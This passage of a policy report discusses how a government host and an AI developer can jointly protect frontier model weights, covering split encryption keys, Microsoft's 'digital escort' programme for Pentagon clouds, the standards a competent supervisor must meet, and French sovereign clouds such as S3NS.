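A partner from another employer may be harder to recruit into wrongdoing but easier to fool. In the earlier example, a dishonest employee had a 5% chance of getting past a partner, for an annual risk of about 0.05%. If an outside partner cut that chance to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.01%. But if the outsider understood so little of the work that the chance rose to 20%, the risk would be 0.2%, four times as high as with a colleague. Pairing staff from different employers therefore helps only if they know enough about each other's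 jobs.

### Dividing the encryption key

Account rules don't stop an agency that owns the building from removing the drives. To guard against that, the developer and the host could each hold part of the key that decrypts the stored weights.

The key to the weights can be split into two shares, one for the developer and one for the host, so that neither share reveals anything by itself. Cutting the key in half would instead give each holder half of it. Suppose the key is 1011. The developer picks four random binary digits, say 0110, as its share. The host's share has a 1 wherever the key and the developer's share differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101. Comparing the two shares in the same way produces 1011 again. Either share alone is consistent with every possible key, so it doesn't help its holder read the weights. A real key would be much longer, typically 256 digits.

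A divided key protects only stored copies of the weights, just like a key that the developer holds alone. The machine running the model would still need two-person control.

Cloud customers already use a simpler separation of keys from data. In November 2026, Eviden, the products arm of the French technology group Atos, announced that its key-management system would work with Microsoft's Azure cloud, so that customers can use Azure while keeping control of sensitive keys (Eviden, 2026). Those customers are protecting their data from the company that owns the machines. With model weights, the developer would keep a key from the host, which is also its customer.

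That lets the developer stop the service by withholding its share. If the machines restart once a week for maintenance and each restart needs both shares, the service would stop within a week. The host gains no new power, since it could already stop the service by cutting the electricity. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who objected to Anthropic's supposed "approval role", would be unlikely to welcome a model that needed the developer's approval every week.

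There are ways to soften this, though each one costs the developer some protection:

- **Automatic restarts.** A tamper-resistant device could release the key to any machine running software that both sides have approved. Restarting would then need nobody's consent, but the developer could still block a repair that changed the software.
- **A third share.** With a slightly different method, any two of three shares can rebuild the key, and an independent trustee could hold the third. The customer and the trustee could then restart the model without the developer. They could also decrypt a copy without it.
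- **A sealed emergency share.** The host could keep the developer's share in a tamper-evident container and open it in a crisis. The developer would find out at the next inspection, too late to prevent a copy but with clear evidence of when the host could have made one.

A military customer would probably find the sealed share easiest to accept, because no outsider could delay it during an operation.

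Congress hasn't required any of these designs. Section 1513 (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Defense Information Assurance Program*) directs the Pentagon to base its AI security framework on existing NIST publications as far as feasible. Those publications include dual authorisation as an option but don't specify who should employ the two approvers.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

In an escort arrangement, an expert who isn't allowed to touch a system tells a cleared person what to type. The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China this way for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The systems held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5, including material that directly supports military operations.

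The escort arrangement began as a way to save money. The department required anyone handling such data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but much of Microsoft's workforce was abroad. Pentagon officials suggested that Microsoft hire American citizens to maintain the cloud. Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with the officials, called the escorts "the path of least resistance" and told ProPublica that the labour costs of the officials' suggestion would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive.

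A repair began when a Microsoft engineer in China filed a request online. An escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or fixing a bug, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the government system.

Microsoft hired many of its escorts through staffing companies. One, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Its job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but listed specific technical skills as "nice to have". Many escorts had recently left the military and still held clearances from their service. A current escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell."

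The escort spoke anonymously, but people who designed the system described a similar weakness. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on it, said an escort would have no idea if a program called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He thought such a program could do only limited damage, and that the escort's main job was to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data. He believed the arrangement provided a recording and a witness but could not prevent bad acts.

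Microsoft replied that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customer systems, that escorts received specific training, and that an employee in the United States reviewed requests. It also used automated code reviews. These measures could well have caught some attacks. But the escorts themselves were supposed to be a safeguard, and NIST's guidance for on-site maintenance already recommended that people who supervise uncleared workers be technically qualified.

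Several people had warned Microsoft. A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy opposed the idea before it began. A project manager at Lockheed Martin, which helped hire the first escorts, worried the pay would not attract people with the "right eyes" for the job. In 2024, Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, complained to a Defense Department hotline. The inspector general of the department's IT agency interviewed Schiller and three others, then closed the case and passed the information to management.

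The wording of Microsoft's security plan made it hard for the Pentagon to understand the escort arrangement. The 125-page plan, which Microsoft submitted in February 2025 and ProPublica obtained, mentioned escorts for "non-screened personnel" but did not explain that some of these people were foreigners working abroad, or that the escorts might work for a staffing company. Microsoft had demonstrated the process to its outside assessor, Kratos, but not directly to federal officials. Microsoft paid Kratos for the assessment, which government rules allow. When ProPublica first asked the Pentagon's IT agency about the escorts, a spokesman contacted more than three dozen people there and found no one who knew about them.

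### The Pentagon's response

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department clouds within days of the July report. The Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems* records that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent the company a formal letter of concern and required an outside audit, at no cost to taxpayers, of the code its Chinese engineers had submitted. He also ordered a separate investigation into whether anyone in the programme had harmed the department's systems.

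In September 2025, the Pentagon changed its cloud security rules to ban personnel from adversarial countries, ProPublica reported. Other foreign workers may still work under escort, but the escort now "must be technically qualified in the code/system or technology." The cloud company must also keep logs that identify the worker and the escort, their countries of origin, the commands they ran and the settings they changed.

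Congress went further in December. The new law orders the Pentagon to bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to its clouds. According to GovWin IQ, the ban is section 1692 of the defence authorisation act and applies even when an American citizen supervises the work. The Pentagon had to brief Congress on the changes by June 2026 and must do so every year for the next three years.

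The results of the inquiries remain secret. In August 2025, it was unclear who would carry out the audit, and ProPublica reported in a 2026 podcast that the Pentagon would not comment on whether its investigation had found anything. The case shows that the check was weak, but there is no public evidence that an engineer in China misused the arrangement, and nobody outside the government can tell whether anyone did.

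Escorts may also still be in use. Microsoft confirmed to ProPublica that it had used a similar arrangement in GCC, another of its government clouds, but declined to say whether it would keep using escorts.

### What a useful watcher needs to know

At a classified site, the developer's engineers would be cleared Americans, so there would be less reason to suspect them than there was with uncleared engineers in a rival country. But the gap in knowledge between them and the host's staff could be just as wide. Suppose an engineer tells a host administrator that the model keeps crashing and that the next step is to save the contents of the machine's memory for analysis. That is a normal way to investigate a crash, but the saved file would also contain the model's weights. An administrator who didn't know this would approve the command, watch the engineer run it, and record in good faith that nothing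 unusual had happened.

An untrained watcher can still help prevent the theft of model weights, because anyone can enforce a rule against portable drives or ask why a two-terabyte file has appeared. Such a watcher is less able to prevent changes to the model's behaviour. An engineer could make a filter much stricter by changing its threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, and a watcher who did not know what the number meant would not know to object.

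The September 2025 rule sets a sensible standard for host staff too, even where it doesn't apply to them. A qualified watcher should be able to predict what a command will do before anyone runs it. The host can make this easier by asking for commands in writing, testing them on a separate machine, and having a second specialist review any command that reads the weights.

This makes supervision expensive. A host whose staff understand the serving software well enough to check every repair may still need the developer's engineers, partly because checking a repair is usually easier than working out what went wrong. A few good reviewers could supervise a larger team of engineers, provided that routine work didn't require a reviewer around the clock.

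Secondment is one way to find such a reviewer. A developer's employee would join the government for a fixed period, work under its orders, and then return to the company. The secondee would understand the commands but would be checking former colleagues, might own shares in the developer, and would probably hope for a good job on returning. The agency might also ask the secondee whether to accept the developer's next model. It could require the secondee to sell any shares and stay out of purchasing decisions, but it couldn't remove the wish to please a future employer. Someone who had left the developer for good would be more independent, though their knowledge of its software would soon go out of date.

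### Local operators, American technology

France and Germany have set up "sovereign" clouds, in which a local company runs American technology so that the data and its administrators stay under European control. This division of work resembles that of host-run Claude but covers an entire cloud.

In Germany, Delos, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, has an agreement to operate a public-sector cloud based on Microsoft's technology, according to Technology Magazine (2025). Bleu does similar work in France, offering Microsoft's Azure and Microsoft 365 services. Orange Business describes it as a joint venture owned equally by the telecoms company Orange and the consultancy Capgemini, with its own operating resources. *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reported in October that Bleu had opened to customers generally with several dozen services and expected to have about a hundred by the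 end of the year.

S3NS, a French joint venture between the defence company Thales and Google, is a clearer example of this division. According to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, Google supplies the software, including its AI components, while S3NS runs the data centres, controls access to the data and operates the cloud. S3NS also has access to Google's source code, which is access that American cloud companies rarely give.

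Thales is describing its own business, but the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, has checked the arrangement. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* grants S3NS its SecNumCloud qualification, a security approval for cloud services that handle sensitive data. The requirements cover who the administrators are, where they work and which subcontractors they use. Administrators must work from dedicated, isolated computers. LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* explains that the current version of the standard aims to keep hosting, support and administration in France or the European Economic Area. ANSSI's scheme requires annual audits and a full review every three years, which is more outside scrutiny than the escort programme appears to have received.

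Before a Google update reaches customers, S3NS sends it to a "quarantine" cloud that holds no customer data. There, automated tools open the programs, check them against security criteria and compare their behaviour with that of the previous version. S3NS then decides whether to install the update.

S3NS has about five million components to check each year. If a person spent one minute on each, the work would take about 83,000 hours a year, or roughly 50 full-time employees, and S3NS has nearly 200 people in total. It therefore has to rely mainly on automated tools, which may miss a carefully hidden change.

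A government that hosts a frontier model could treat the serving software and filters in much the same way. S3NS can read Google's source code to work out what a program does, but nobody can yet read a model's weights reliably enough to rule out a hidden behaviour, so the host would have to rely mostly on testing the new model's answers. A French operator could face this problem in practice too, because Thales plans to offer managed AI services on S3NS.

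S3NS can refuse an update from Google, but it would struggle if the updates stopped. Scaleway's *SecNumCloud* argues that even a qualified cloud would become steadily less secure if a foreign government cut it off from its supplier, because the operator could no longer fix new flaws. Scaleway is a rival cloud company and has an interest in saying this, but the argument is sound. SKEMA Publika (2026), a French think tank, warns that dependence is often hidden in the software that administers and secures a system, and compares it to European dependence on the United States for the F-35 fighter.

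If the developer stopped supplying new versions of a frontier model on a closed network, the weights wouldn't become more vulnerable, but the software that serves them could, as people discovered flaws in it. A host with the source code, the legal right to change it and enough skilled staff could make its own repairs. S3NS has access to Google's code, which Thales says helps it audit the software. Maintaining that software without Google would be a much larger job than auditing it, and American cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on theirs.
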